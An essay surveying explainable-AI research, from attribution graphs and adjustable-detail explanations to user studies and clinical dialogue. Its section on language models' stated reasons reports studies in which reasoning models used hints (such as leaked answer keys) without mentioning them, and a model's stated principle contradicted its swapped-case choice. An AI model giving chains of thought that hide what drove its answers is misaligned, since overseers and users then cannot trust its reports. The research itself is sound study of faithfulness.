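His example from AI is an image classifier that labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel a banana, but labelled the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. One could explain the mistake by listing the yellow pixels. "The picture is mostly yellow" follows from that list and probably covers many other pictures that the classifier would mistake for bananas. Buijsman calls this plausible and doesn't claim that anyone has tested it.

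The same reasoning favours groups over single features in the Dallas case. "A feature for Texas was active" follows from "the feature for Texas law was active", and should still hold when a different prompt activates a different Texas feature. Ameisen and colleagues found direct evidence that single features can be too narrow. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. Larger transcoders had even narrower features.

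This weakens the argument that detail keeps options open. The features can be combined into a general "say 'during'" group, but so far people have to identify by hand which ones belong together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise a similar worry about science in general, where it is often unclear whether higher-level laws, such as those of thermodynamics, can be derived from particle physics.

An explanation can also be too abstract. The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall objected to Woodward's approach with the example of a pigeon that pecks because it met "something stimulating", defined as a red object, food, a tickle on the chin or an electrical signal in its brain. This is more abstract than "red" and covers every case in which the pigeon pecks, yet it is a worse explanation. Buijsman, following Thomas Blanchard, answers that a good explanation must also be specific, leaving out alternatives that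 make no difference in the case at hand. For Haiku, the equivalent of "something stimulating" would be "either its Texas features were active or a researcher had switched on 'say Austin' by hand".

Which details of the Dallas answer are relevant depends on the contrast in the question, so specificity doesn't pick out a single best level. The Texas branch explains why Haiku answered Austin rather than Sacramento, while the capital branch, which the one-sentence version omits, explains why it answered Austin rather than some word that isn't a capital. If the question is whether Haiku memorised the answer, the explanation must also include the shortcut, because both routes were active.

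Buijsman also values breadth, including how many different systems an explanation covers. One classifier recognised a fish called the tench by the fingers in the picture, because the training photographs mostly showed people holding the fish. The explanation that an irrelevant detail accompanied the right label in the training data covers both this mistake and a hiring system for engineers that rejected women. It doesn't refer to any feature inside either network. It is unclear how broad the Dallas explanation is. Lindsey and colleagues mention earlier studies that found two-step recall in language models, but not in every case, and they leave open how far their own findings apply to other models.

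Accuracy counts too, but Buijsman gives no rule for trading it against breadth. He says only that a small decision tree might explain more than a larger and somewhat more accurate one. He also sets aside what the recipient already knows, which is a limitation here because someone who has never heard of Austin will learn little from "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin".

For a curious user, the sentence with the California contrast seems the best available version. The researchers who made the graph need more detail and can use it. They say a trained reader can usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours, when the method works at all. An auditor who has to rule out a hidden problem needs even more detail, but the current method can't provide it reliably. More features from a substitute that leaves much unexplained would not let her rule the problem out.

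### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for analysing any machine that processes information, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply them to neural networks. The computational level covers what the machine's goal is and why that goal is appropriate. The algorithmic level covers the representations the machine uses and the steps it carries out on them. The implementation level covers how those steps happen physically, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi include in it both the multiplications by the network's weights and the hardware that performs them.

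In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), the philosopher Carlos Zednik treats these levels more as a guide to different questions than as three resolutions, of which the computational level would be the coarsest. He connects the computational level with what a system does and why, the algorithmic level with how it does it, and the implementation level with where in the system it happens. Which of these questions an explanation needs to answer depends on who it is for.

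The Dallas case suggests that both views are partly right. The levels behave like resolutions in that each step up from the weights discards detail. Going from the weights to an algorithm discards some, since many settings of the weights could carry out the same steps. Going from the algorithm to a statement of what Haiku does discards more. "It names the capital of the state that contains the city" is true both of a model that first identifies the state as Texas and of one that has memorised a list of cities.

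But most changes in resolution in this case happen within a single level. The feature graph, the grouped graph and the sentence about Texas all describe steps and representations, so all three are at the algorithmic level. An explanation at the computational level can also include more or less detail, such as a list of the cities that Haiku gets wrong.

Explaining why the goal is appropriate requires facts about the model's training and the texts it learned from. A language model learns to predict text, and people often write true sentences about state capitals, so naming the right capital is a good way to predict the next word. Even a perfect attribution graph for the Dallas prompt would not include these facts, and merging features or groups inside Haiku will never produce them.

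## Explanations whose level of detail can be adjusted

The researchers at Anthropic had to group features by hand to get a coarser account of the Dallas answer. *Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) describes a program that makes its explanations coarser or finer when the user asks. Bayani and Mitsch argue that the detail people need depends on their situation and goal as well as their background, so even one engineer may need several levels.

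### Asking for a more abstract answer

Bayani and Mitsch explain several systems, including a neural network that keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. The pole has two segments joined by a free hinge, which makes it hard to balance. The network receives seven measurements, including the angles of the segments and the velocity of the cart, and outputs a torque and an estimate of how good the current state is.

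In one exchange, a user asks in which circumstances the network outputs a high torque while the first segment rotates slowly. Fanoos returns 32 descriptions. When the user asks for a more abstract answer, Fanoos replaces them with three.

Each description is usually a combination of simple terms. For example, one covers states where the first segment's angle and rotation are near normal, the second segment's angle is high but its rate of change is low, and the cart's velocity is low. Fanoos finds such descriptions in four steps:

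1. It divides the possible inputs into boxes, each of which gives a range for every measurement.
2. For each box, it calculates a range that is certain to include every output the network could give there. It discards boxes that can't contain a case the user asked about and cuts the others into smaller boxes, down to a set size.
3. It checks which terms from a prepared list, such as "angle high", hold throughout each remaining box, and keeps the most specific ones.
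4. It chooses enough of these terms to cover all the boxes and removes any that are redundant.

When a user asks for a more abstract explanation, Fanoos mainly enlarges the boxes, either by repeating the analysis with larger ones or by merging neighbouring ones. A larger box usually needs a broader term to describe it, so nobody has to label the terms by how abstract they are.

Larger boxes tend to include more irrelevant states. When the question is about everything that could happen, the answer should cover every relevant state but may also cover irrelevant ones. The user can therefore rely on the three descriptions to include all the cases she asked about, but the network may not output a high torque in every state they describe.

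The new answer differs from the old one by more than merged lines. Fanoos chooses at random whether to cut a box into two or three, so the boxes from one analysis may not fit inside the boxes from another. In that case, neither answer has a higher resolution in the exact sense. The vocabulary changes too. When Bayani and Mitsch compared answers about the pole before and after a request, a median of only about 6% of all the terms used appeared in both.

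They tested Fanoos in more than 130 simulated interactions. A request for more abstraction removed a median of 2.5 descriptions for the pole and 7.5 for their other system, a model of computer processor usage, so the exchange that went from 32 descriptions to three is far from typical. The answers changed in the right direction, but the test had no human users, so it doesn't show whether anyone would find the new answers easier to use.

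### A smaller network with a longer explanation

A coarser analysis gives a shorter answer in Fanoos but a longer one in the method that *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) proposes.

The explanandum is why an image classifier put a particular picture in its class. The explanans is a *sufficient* set of pixels, which means that fixing their values guarantees the same class however the other pixels vary within a fixed range. The set of all pixels is always sufficient, so the aim is to find a *minimal* set, one that stops being sufficient if any pixel is removed.

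The standard method starts with all the pixels fixed and tries to release them one at a time. At each step, a verification program has to prove that the predicted class still can't change, which takes a long time for a large network.

Bassan and colleagues speed this up by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range for each class, and that range always includes the original network's output for the class. If the lowest value for the predicted class is above the highest value for every other class, the original network must predict that class too. Any set of pixels sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original.

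The reverse isn't true. Bassan and colleagues show this with a toy network that has three inputs and three hidden neurons. For the input (0, 1, 1), it outputs 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2, so it predicts class 2. The table shows what happens when some inputs keep their values and the rest vary between 0 and 1. (The paper simplifies the merging for this example.)

| Inputs that keep their values | Network | Class 1 | Class 2 | Proven sufficient? |
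|---|---|---|---|---|
| second and third | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | yes |
| second and third | all three hidden neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | yes |
| third only | all three hidden neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | no, the ranges overlap |
| third only | two hidden neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | yes |

When the ranges overlap, the algorithm takes an input for which the small network fails and runs it through the original network. If the original network's answer changes, the pixel has to stay in the explanation. If it doesn't, the failure came from the merging, so the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. This step, called refinement, narrows the ranges, which lets the algorithm release more pixels.

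So a finer version of the network yields a smaller explanation. This can happen because resolution here refers to the network the algorithm analyses, while length refers to the list of pixels the recipient sees. The theoretical limit on short explanations doesn't rule this out, since the list covers only inputs close to one picture.

The next table compares the method with a search that uses only the original network. The time is the average for a complete search. The last two columns show how many pixels were left in the explanation if the search had to stop early, after 100 seconds for digits, 1,000 for objects and 10,000 for traffic signs.

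| Pictures | Time, original only | Time, merging and refining | Pixels left, original only | Pixels left, merging and refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| animals and vehicles | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

A finer network gives a smaller explanation only if there is enough time to check it. In a separate test on the digits, Bassan and colleagues fixed the network's size for each run and stopped after 100 seconds. The explanation had 507 pixels with 10% of the neurons, 286 with 50% and 373 with 90%.

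Some other methods are much faster but don't guarantee that their explanations are sufficient. One of them, Anchors, took about half a second per digit, but only 25% of its explanations were sufficient. For the pictures of animals and vehicles, only 3% were.

The guarantee is an advantage, but 204 pixels out of 784 is a lot for a person to take in, and the list doesn't show how the network uses them. Bassan and colleagues adopt the common view that smaller explanations are more meaningful, but they don't test it on people.

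### What people prefer

In experiments, people often prefer more detailed explanations. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, generated explanations for a logic-based program's conclusions about bad weather and illegal activity at sea. They could shorten an explanation by leaving out trivial logical steps, the general rules that connect evidence to conclusions, or background knowledge. They recruited 123 people online and analysed the answers of 111. Each person saw six pairs of shorter and longer explanations side by side, and rated both explanations in each pair on five questions about how clear, complete and satisfying they were.

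Participants generally rated the longer explanation higher, and in ten comparisons the difference was significant on all five questions. But restoring the trivial logical steps made no significant difference, and 65% of those who saw that comparison said the longer version added nothing helpful. They also saw no need for a heatwave explanation to point out that 35 degrees is more than 25. The general rules were more welcome. In a separate study of five experts with a defence background, one was glad to learn that the term "illegal fishing activities" can cover activities that don't involve fish.

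Seeing both versions side by side probably makes people favor the longer one, because they notice what the shorter one leaves out. Blom and colleagues say they measured preferences, not whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision. They also cite experiments by Bechlivanidis and colleagues in which people preferred detailed explanations even when they considered the details irrelevant. A preference for detail is therefore weak evidence that the detail is useful.

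Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, found a more mixed pattern with software agents that act on beliefs and goals. In his running example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts, one of which is that Ann, who has better coffee, isn't in her office. The answer to "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has only two parts: the agent had its own card, and it preferred using it. The second answer is shorter because it only has to explain why the agent chose one card over the other.

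Winikoff showed people three scenarios with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. He collected 161 responses and analysed 104. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none. Afterwards, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six scenarios. People preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two, and showed no significant preference in the other two.

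Trust followed a different pattern. The contrastive group trusted both systems more than the full-explanation group did, with medians on a five-point scale of 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. But trust in the group without explanations didn't differ significantly from trust in either of the other groups. The experiment didn't test whether participants could predict what the robot or the drone would do next.

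### What helps people predict a system

An older series of experiments did test prediction. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants either saw its formula or didn't. All four versions gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments in the test, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

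In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the formula with two facts were best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw the formula with eight facts did worst, behind even those who saw no formula. The researchers got the same results from 750 new participants when they scaled the prices down to typical American levels. So seeing a short formula helped people predict the model, but a long one seemed to get in their way.

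Being able to predict the model didn't make people use it better. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than its users, so they would have done better to follow its predictions. But people who saw the short formula followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model.

A later experiment, reported in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), supports only part of this. People had to use explanations to work out which of two hidden models was more accurate. The simplest kind of explanation worked best, in line with the apartment study, but the number of features had no detectable effect. The experiment isn't a strict replication, because people had to pick the better model rather than predict what one model would do.

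In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let people choose the level of detail. They gave 43 people without technical knowledge access to 36 cards, each of which answered one question about an algorithm. Austria's employment agency had planned to use the algorithm to estimate job-seekers' chances of finding work. The cards came in three levels of detail, and participants started with the basic ones and could ask for others at any time. Twelve people worked alone and 31 worked in eight groups. They all answered four questions about a fictional job-seeker called Harald, including how the algorithm would rate his chances.

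Extra detail is not much use to people who don't know where to find it. The basic card showed the importance of each factor only roughly, and the exact numbers were on a more detailed card. People working alone often found them and calculated Harald's score, but none of the groups did. In one group, a member said, "To calculate it, I need an exact value for the weighting", but the group ended up guessing.

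In the scores that Schmude and colleagues report, people working alone averaged about 3.2 correct answers out of four, compared with 2.2 for the groups. The sample is small, though, and everyone had access to the same cards, so the study can't show which level of detail helped. The two groups made up mainly of job-seekers, the people the algorithm would have rated, were the most likely to give up.

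People's ratings of their understanding were a poor guide to how well they did. After using the cards, 20 of the 43 participants gave the same rating as before, 12 gave a higher one and 11 a lower one. One person whose rating rose from 1 to 4 out of 5 got only two of the four answers right, while another whose rating fell from 5 to 4 got all four right. A company that tests its explanations by asking customers whether they understood them may therefore keep a version that customers understand less well.

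### What helps people catch mistakes

More detail can also make mistakes harder to notice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in their experiment. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who saw the formula corrected the prediction less than people who didn't, even though the formula showed the number that caused the mistake.

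The likely reason is that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, with 1,000 people, participants estimated every price themselves before they learned about the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the mistakes better than people in the first two experiments had. In the fourth, some participants got a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

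Explanations can also make people suspect mistakes that aren't there. In two of Winikoff's scenarios, people who got a full explanation were less likely to believe the system had done the right thing than people who got no explanation. Winikoff describes the systems as trustworthy, so these doubts were probably misplaced. He suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce confidence. He also cites a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve understanding but did help people judge who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

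None of these experiments tested whether people catch more mistakes when they can adjust the level of detail themselves. The apartment study gives some reason to doubt that they would, because the note that helped people drew their attention to the apartment and added no information about the model. Someone who hasn't noticed the three bathrooms has no reason to adjust the explanation's level of detail.

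## Systems that explain themselves

Fanoos is a separate program from the neural network it describes. Engineers can also build systems that report the reasons for their own behaviour. The person receiving the report often has no other information about what happened, so they depend heavily on the system to report reliably.

### A coffee machine and an app

*In Terms of Explainability* uses the example of a smart coffee machine that takes orders at its own terminal or through a smart-home app. Bob tries several times to order at the terminal, then gives up. Later, the app notifies him that the order failed because cleaning was still in progress. The app is the explainer, and the explanandum is something the coffee machine did.

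The paper gives the explaining system and the explained system separate contexts, because the two contexts can differ in time, place and the people involved. Bob's order failed in the kitchen, and the explanation reached him afterwards on his phone. An explanation can also come before or during the event, such as a notice on the terminal, which would have saved Bob several attempts.

The two systems can also swap roles, though the paper gives no example. Suppose Bob orders through the app, nothing happens, and the machine's display reports that the app sent the order without a cup size. The machine is now the explainer, and the app's behaviour is the explanandum. The swap changes which facts the explainer has, since the app has only the machine's status reports and the machine has only the messages that reach it. If the app never sends the order, the machine has no record of anything to explain.

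If one system fills both roles, the paper calls it self-explainable. Bohlender and Köhl use the same test and note that human engineers normally provide the explanation by writing a manual. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a survey, adds that a self-explaining system must generate and present its explanations on its own while running. A simplified model of the system becomes an explanation only when someone or something adapts it to an audience and communicates it.

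A self-explaining machine has direct access to its own state, but its reports depend on the same sensors as its behaviour. If a faulty sensor signals that cleaning is still in progress, the machine will refuse the order and give cleaning as the reason. A separate app that also measured the machine's power consumption might detect that something was wrong.

### Nine requirements

*In Terms of Explainability* defines an explanation as information that contributes to a person's understanding of an explanandum, in a given context and for a given goal. The person represents a target group, such as the machine's users or its maintenance workers. Bohlender and Köhl's stronger definition required the explanation to make the person understand. The weaker version allows explanations that are coarse or take several messages. For example, "The machine was busy" would count as an explanation for a user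 who had thought the machine was broken.

The paper then sets out nine requirements for a system that explains. The last column of the table applies them to Bob's order.

| Requirement | What it demands | In Bob's case |
|---|---|---|
| Producibility | The system has some means of producing explanations. | The app can turn the machine's status into a message. |
| Understandability | The information helps the target group understand. | Bob learns why he got no coffee. |
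| Presentation | People in the group can take in the form. | He gets a sentence and not an error code. |
| Content | They can make sense of what it says. | The message mentions cleaning and not a valve number. |
| Correctness | The explanation follows from provably correct models of the system and its context. | Cleaning really was in progress, and it really does block orders. |
| Goodness | The explanation is correct and measurably helps. | Bob can now say when to try again. |
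| Timing | The system can explain before, during or after the event. | The message could have come while he was at the terminal. |
| Scope | The system can explain one case or the general pattern. | The message covers this order or all orders during cleaning. |
| Modelability | The recipient, context, explained system and explanation can all be modelled. | The app has some representation of what Bob already knows. |

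Resolution has no row of its own. The paper mentions the complexity and completeness of an explanation's content, and the amount of information in it, but leaves them out of the nine to keep the list general.

A colleague explaining the failed order to Bob would already have a rough idea of what he knows, but a machine needs an explicit model of him, and that model can be wrong. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* describes some remedies. The explainer can ask the recipient questions, learn a simple model of him, or choose an explanation that would work for several possible recipients. The last option probably makes the explanation longer, because it has to include things that some of those recipients already know.

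### A model, a belief and a target

*Behavior-Driven Explainability* makes the recipient's knowledge part of a formula. It uses a pattern that Fey, Fränzle and Drechsler published in 2022, which has three parts:

- a model M, which describes how the system behaves;
- a belief B, which is the background knowledge about the situation;
- a target T, which is the phenomenon that needs explaining.

The explainer and the recipient each have their own model and belief. The recipient needs an explanation when T doesn't follow from hers. The explainer then uses its own model and belief to find an X such that

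M, B + X ⊨ T,

where M and B are the recipient's and the symbol ⊨ means that everything on the left together justifies T. The explanation is the premise that she was missing.

The paper's example is a function f(a, b, m), which multiplies a by b and stores the result in a computer's memory, starting at byte m. A programmer calls it with m = 0, 12, 24 and 34. The first three calls work, but on the fourth the processor throws an exception, an error signal that interrupts the program. The paper doesn't spell out what the programmer knows, but it could be this:

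- M: the function multiplies two numbers and stores the 32-bit result at address m.
- B: the calls with 0, 12 and 24 worked, and the latest call used 34.
- T: the latest call caused a "misaligned address" exception.

Nothing in M or B makes 34 different from 24, so T doesn't follow. The missing X is the rule that the processor throws this exception when it has to store a 32-bit word at an address that isn't divisible by 4. Dividing 34 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so T now follows. The other three addresses leave no remainder, which is why those calls worked.

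A program can find this X if the developers have described the system in short scenarios that each list conditions, actions and a result. The program picks out the scenarios whose result includes T, chooses those that best match what happened, and turns their conditions and actions into a sentence. If the programmer asks when the processor throws this exception in general, three scenarios match. Two cover instructions that store 32-bit words, and the third covers 16-bit half-words, which need only an even address.

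The program can add a counterfactual (with m = 24, there would have been no exception) or a recommendation (to keep m divisible by 4). In the pattern, a counterfactual explanation replaces the programmer's false belief that 34 was like 24, instead of adding a new belief.

In this pattern, only T constrains resolution. If T is just "something went wrong", it is enough to say that 34 isn't a permitted address here. If T also includes the error code and the address that the processor recorded, X has to account for those as well. So T sets a minimum level of detail but no maximum. T would also follow from the processor's entire manual, as long as the manual contains the rule. The paper lets the program summarise the matching scenarios "if possible", but gives no measure of how much to summarise them.

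The formula doesn't require X to be true, either. T also follows from "The processor throws this exception at every address above 30", which fits all four calls. The programmer could be satisfied with this explanation for some time, since it would also be right about addresses 38 and 42, but it would be wrong about address 40.

The method in *Behavior-Driven Explainability* is stricter than the formula, because it takes X from the developers' scenarios. But scenarios describe what a system is supposed to do, so the paper accepts that a particular event can be explained only if the implementation stays close to them. If a bug made the processor throw the exception at address 24, the reason in the closest scenario wouldn't apply.

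### A language model's stated reasons

Nobody has written scenarios that cover everything a language model does. Many models write a *chain of thought*, a text with intermediate steps, before they answer. People can read this text as an explanation of the answer, and it is much easier to obtain than an explanation read from the model's internals, like the one for the Dallas answer, but it may be plausible without being faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that people can find a model's account of itself convincing when it is unclear whether the account is accurate.

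Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), as Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me*. The Anthropic researchers took multiple-choice questions from two standard collections, MMLU and GPQA, and added hints that pointed to an answer. The six kinds of hint included someone's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata, and information from unauthorised access. The researchers then counted how often the chain of thought mentioned the hint when it had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

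The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so more text didn't mean a more faithful account. Chen and colleagues also studied training that made a model exploit hints more often, but the model still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an omission doesn't make a chain of thought unfaithful. A model's computation happens in many parts of the network at once, so turning it into a sequence of sentences always loses something. A chain that omits the hint may only be incomplete, which would be a low resolution in the five-place sentence.

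They tested this by having three small models answer each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts almost 90% of the time, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the metadata or consisted of black squares next to an answer, extra attempts made little difference. This supports their view for one kind of hint at most. A user also normally sees only one attempt, so a mention of the hint in another attempt wouldn't help her.

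Whether the omission is serious depends on the contrast in the question. If someone asks why the model chose answer C, facts about the subject may be part of the explanation. If they ask why it chose C rather than the answer it gives without the hint, the hint made the difference, and even a coarse explanation has to mention it.

Research from 2026 doesn't settle how far people can rely on stated reasoning. Young repeated the hint test on twelve models with public weights and found that their results differed widely. DeepSeek-R1's result was almost twice as high as in 2025, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) found that how often a model reports an influence depends on how that influence reached it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language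 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that all current measures are stand-ins for faithfulness, and that improvement on one may not carry over to another. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence. In the study, 18 models answered questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Other models then predicted how the first model would answer a similar question. The explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, and the best ones removed about a third of the errors, but a small share of explanations misled every predictor.

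A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model has no access to the process that produces its outputs. The two positions may be compatible. The same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, so the explanation could reflect the model's tendencies even if the model never observes them.

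Some self-explanations are easy to check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input to change their own prediction, then tested whether the prediction changed. Larger models succeeded more often. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) instead inserts a word into a story, such as "secretly" in a story where Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and checks whether the model's verdict changes and whether its explanation mentions the word. Like the hint test, this can catch an explanation that omits a factor that made a difference, but it can also catch one that cites a factor that made none.

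### A bad explanation or none?

In one of Mayne and colleagues' cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the four men.

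Someone who saw only the first answer would probably be satisfied with the explanation. The choice follows from the principle, so the condition M, B + X ⊨ T holds. But a model that really followed this principle would have continued straight on in the second case too. (Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer per question, so chance may have played a part, though Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.)

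*In Terms of Explainability* supports two verdicts on a case like this. Under its first definition, GPT-5.2 may have given a bad explanation, since a false statement could still contribute something to a person's understanding. The paper later revises the definition to count only "provably correct" information, which means GPT-5.2 gave no explanation. Yet the paper concludes that correctness isn't necessary for an explanation and that explanations based on false information are undesirable, which is a reason to call them bad rather than to deny that they are explanations.

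The revised definition is also too strict, because a statement can be true without anyone having proved it. The explanation of the Dallas answer is based on experiments, and nobody has a provably correct model of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even the message to Bob might not qualify, since a completely correct model of a system's surroundings is, according to the paper, hard to achieve.

Requiring truth without proof avoids this problem. An "explanation" can be a message offered as one, or whatever actually accounts for the explanandum. If the principle played no part in GPT-5.2's choice, the model gave a bad explanation in the first sense and none in the second. The five-place sentence uses the second sense. X has to explain E, so a false X leaves that place empty even if R is satisfied. Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement of truth has the same result.

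Whether a false explanation counts as a bad explanation or as none affects how explanations are scored. A false message can make up for being false by being short, clear and well timed if truth is one quality among several, but not if truth is a precondition. Herrewijnen and colleagues give a practical reason for the stricter rule, which is that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and a fluent one may be more misleading than no explanation. Suppose the app gives cleaning as the reason when the water tank is empty. Bob will wait for the cleaning to finish, whereas without the message he might have checked the tank. "The machine wasn't ready" would be less detailed, but true.

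Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that a language model's stated reasons can still be useful as arguments for people to assess, rather than as reports of how the model reached its answer. This changes the explanandum from why the model chose something to why the choice might be right. The principle of not taking active measures is a serious argument for continuing straight on. A person can weigh it without knowing what went on inside GPT-5.2, but can't use it to predict what the model will do next time.

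## A diagnosis discussed with a doctor: when the question changes during the explanation

GPT-5.2 justified its choice in a single message, and Bob's app sent him a single notification. But a doctor who disagrees with a prediction will usually ask a follow-up question, and the answer may raise another that she couldn't have asked at the start.

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, discuss a model that Song and colleagues built to predict whether patients at a military hospital in Beijing would recover consciousness after a brain injury. The model uses a functional MRI scan and a few clinical details to predict a patient's score on a standard 23-point scale for signs of consciousness, and whether the patient will recover within 12 months. It was right 88% of the time on validation data from outside the original sample. Eight patients in that data had regained consciousness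 although doctors had scored them below 7, the legal threshold for a family to withdraw life support. The model had correctly predicted recovery for seven of them.

The developers claim that their model has "good interpretability", which they think will reassure physicians and scientists. Nyrup and Robinson argue that a claim like this has no definite meaning until somebody specifies who has to understand the model and why.

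### Purpose and audience

Their definition of explainability is relative to a conversational context C. An explainer S can explain a phenomenon P, such as a model or a prediction, to an audience A to the degree that S can give A the information A needs to draw certain inferences about P. These are the inferences that serve the purposes salient in C.

In the five-place sentence, P is the explanandum, A is the recipient and the information is the explanans. The definition has no place for resolution. It includes context and purpose instead, and purpose matters most because it determines which inferences count. Nyrup and Robinson, like Páez, treat understanding as an ability, in their case the ability to draw the right conclusions.

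Which conclusions are right depends on what somebody wants to achieve. In one example, Mo says he understands his fridge, meaning he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he says he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there. He is now thinking about repairs, so whether Jill understands the fridge depends on whether she can repair it, even if she doesn't want to.

The person who makes the claim, in this case Mo, therefore sets the purpose, which may differ from what the audience wants. Suppose a health official says the Beijing model must be explainable to doctors so that they can catch its mistakes. An explanation that only reassures the doctors fails by the official's standard, even if reassurance is all they wanted.

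Nyrup and Robinson turn the definition into questions about any system: who the audience is, why it needs an explanation, which inferences it must be able to draw, what information those inferences require, and who will supply it. The developers in Beijing name two audiences. A scientist who wants to know which parts of the brain matter for recovery needs the weight of each predictor across all patients. A doctor advising a family about life support needs to know whether the prediction for this patient could be wrong, and she can't learn that from the weights alone.

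Nyrup and Robinson cite Sendak and colleagues, who built a tool that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had validated it, and which decisions it was meant to support. They weren't interested in what had caused the sepsis, because the treatment was the same regardless. An explainer who had prepared a detailed account of one patient's sepsis would have had the wrong explanandum.

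### An explanation that two people build

Suppose the Beijing model predicts that a patient won't recover. (The patient and the conversation are fictional.) His doctor had expected him to recover, and she asks why. The software's explanation is that the scan counted for more than the clinical details, mainly because of a weak connection between two brain regions. The doctor remembers that the patient was under sedation during the scan, which could have weakened the connection. She then asks whether a typical reading there would have changed the prediction, and it would have. So she asks the development team how the model handles patients under sedation, and learns that there were none in the training data.

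On one view of explanation, conversations like this are the normal case, and the explainer and recipient construct the explanation together. The explainer watches for signs of what the recipient has understood and adjusts his help, while she steers him with questions, objections and puzzled looks. Tailoring the explanation to her in advance isn't enough, because her understanding changes as they talk. They also work out during the conversation, rather than beforehand, what needs explaining and how much detail will help.

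If this is right, nobody can fill in the five places before the conversation starts. Nobody could have told from the doctor's first question that she would later ask about sedation. A longer answer to that first question, such as a ranking of every connection in the scan, wouldn't have answered her last one.

One reply is that each question gets its own five-place sentence. The recipient here is always the doctor.

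| What the doctor wants to know | Explainer (S) | Explanandum (E) | Explanans (X) | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| why the model predicts no recovery | the software | the prediction for this patient | a weak connection in the scan | one pair of brain regions |
| whether that connection made the difference | the software | "no recovery" rather than "recovery" | with a typical reading, the model would have predicted recovery | two values of one connection |
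| how the model handles sedation | the development team | the pattern of predictions for patients under sedation | the model learned only from patients without sedation, so it treats every weak connection as a sign of damage | one statement about the whole group |

The reply handles the changes of question well, and it also handles what the doctor contributes. When she suggests that sedation weakened the connection, she is the explainer, the weak connection is the explanandum and sedation is the explanans. The software couldn't have supplied this explanation, because it had no information about the sedation.

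It works less well when the question isn't clear yet. If the doctor had only said "That can't be right", she might have wanted the reasons for the prediction, or grounds for overruling it. She might not have known which. The software would have to guess, and her reaction to its answer would help settle what she was asking. We can complete the sentence only after such an exchange.

Separate sentences also don't show whether the answers fit together. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) describes a clinic where a staff member, Dana, asks what would change a recommendation to fast-track a patient. With a linear model, the staff can change one factor, such as a blood test result, and predict how the recommendation will change. A chat-based language model can offer equally plausible reasons, but nothing ties them to a small, shared set of commitments that must change in predictable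 ways when a factor changes. The paper's criterion is whether a system shows users a persistent structure that they can inspect, modify and hold accountable. A larger model might do this through editable intermediate steps, so the paper doesn't conclude that language models are unsuitable.

The doctor's second question makes sense only if the software answers it from the same model that produced the first answer. If the software makes up a new reason each time, every row of the table can look complete while the conversation as a whole misleads her. The answers must therefore also be consistent with each other, which no single five-place sentence specifies.

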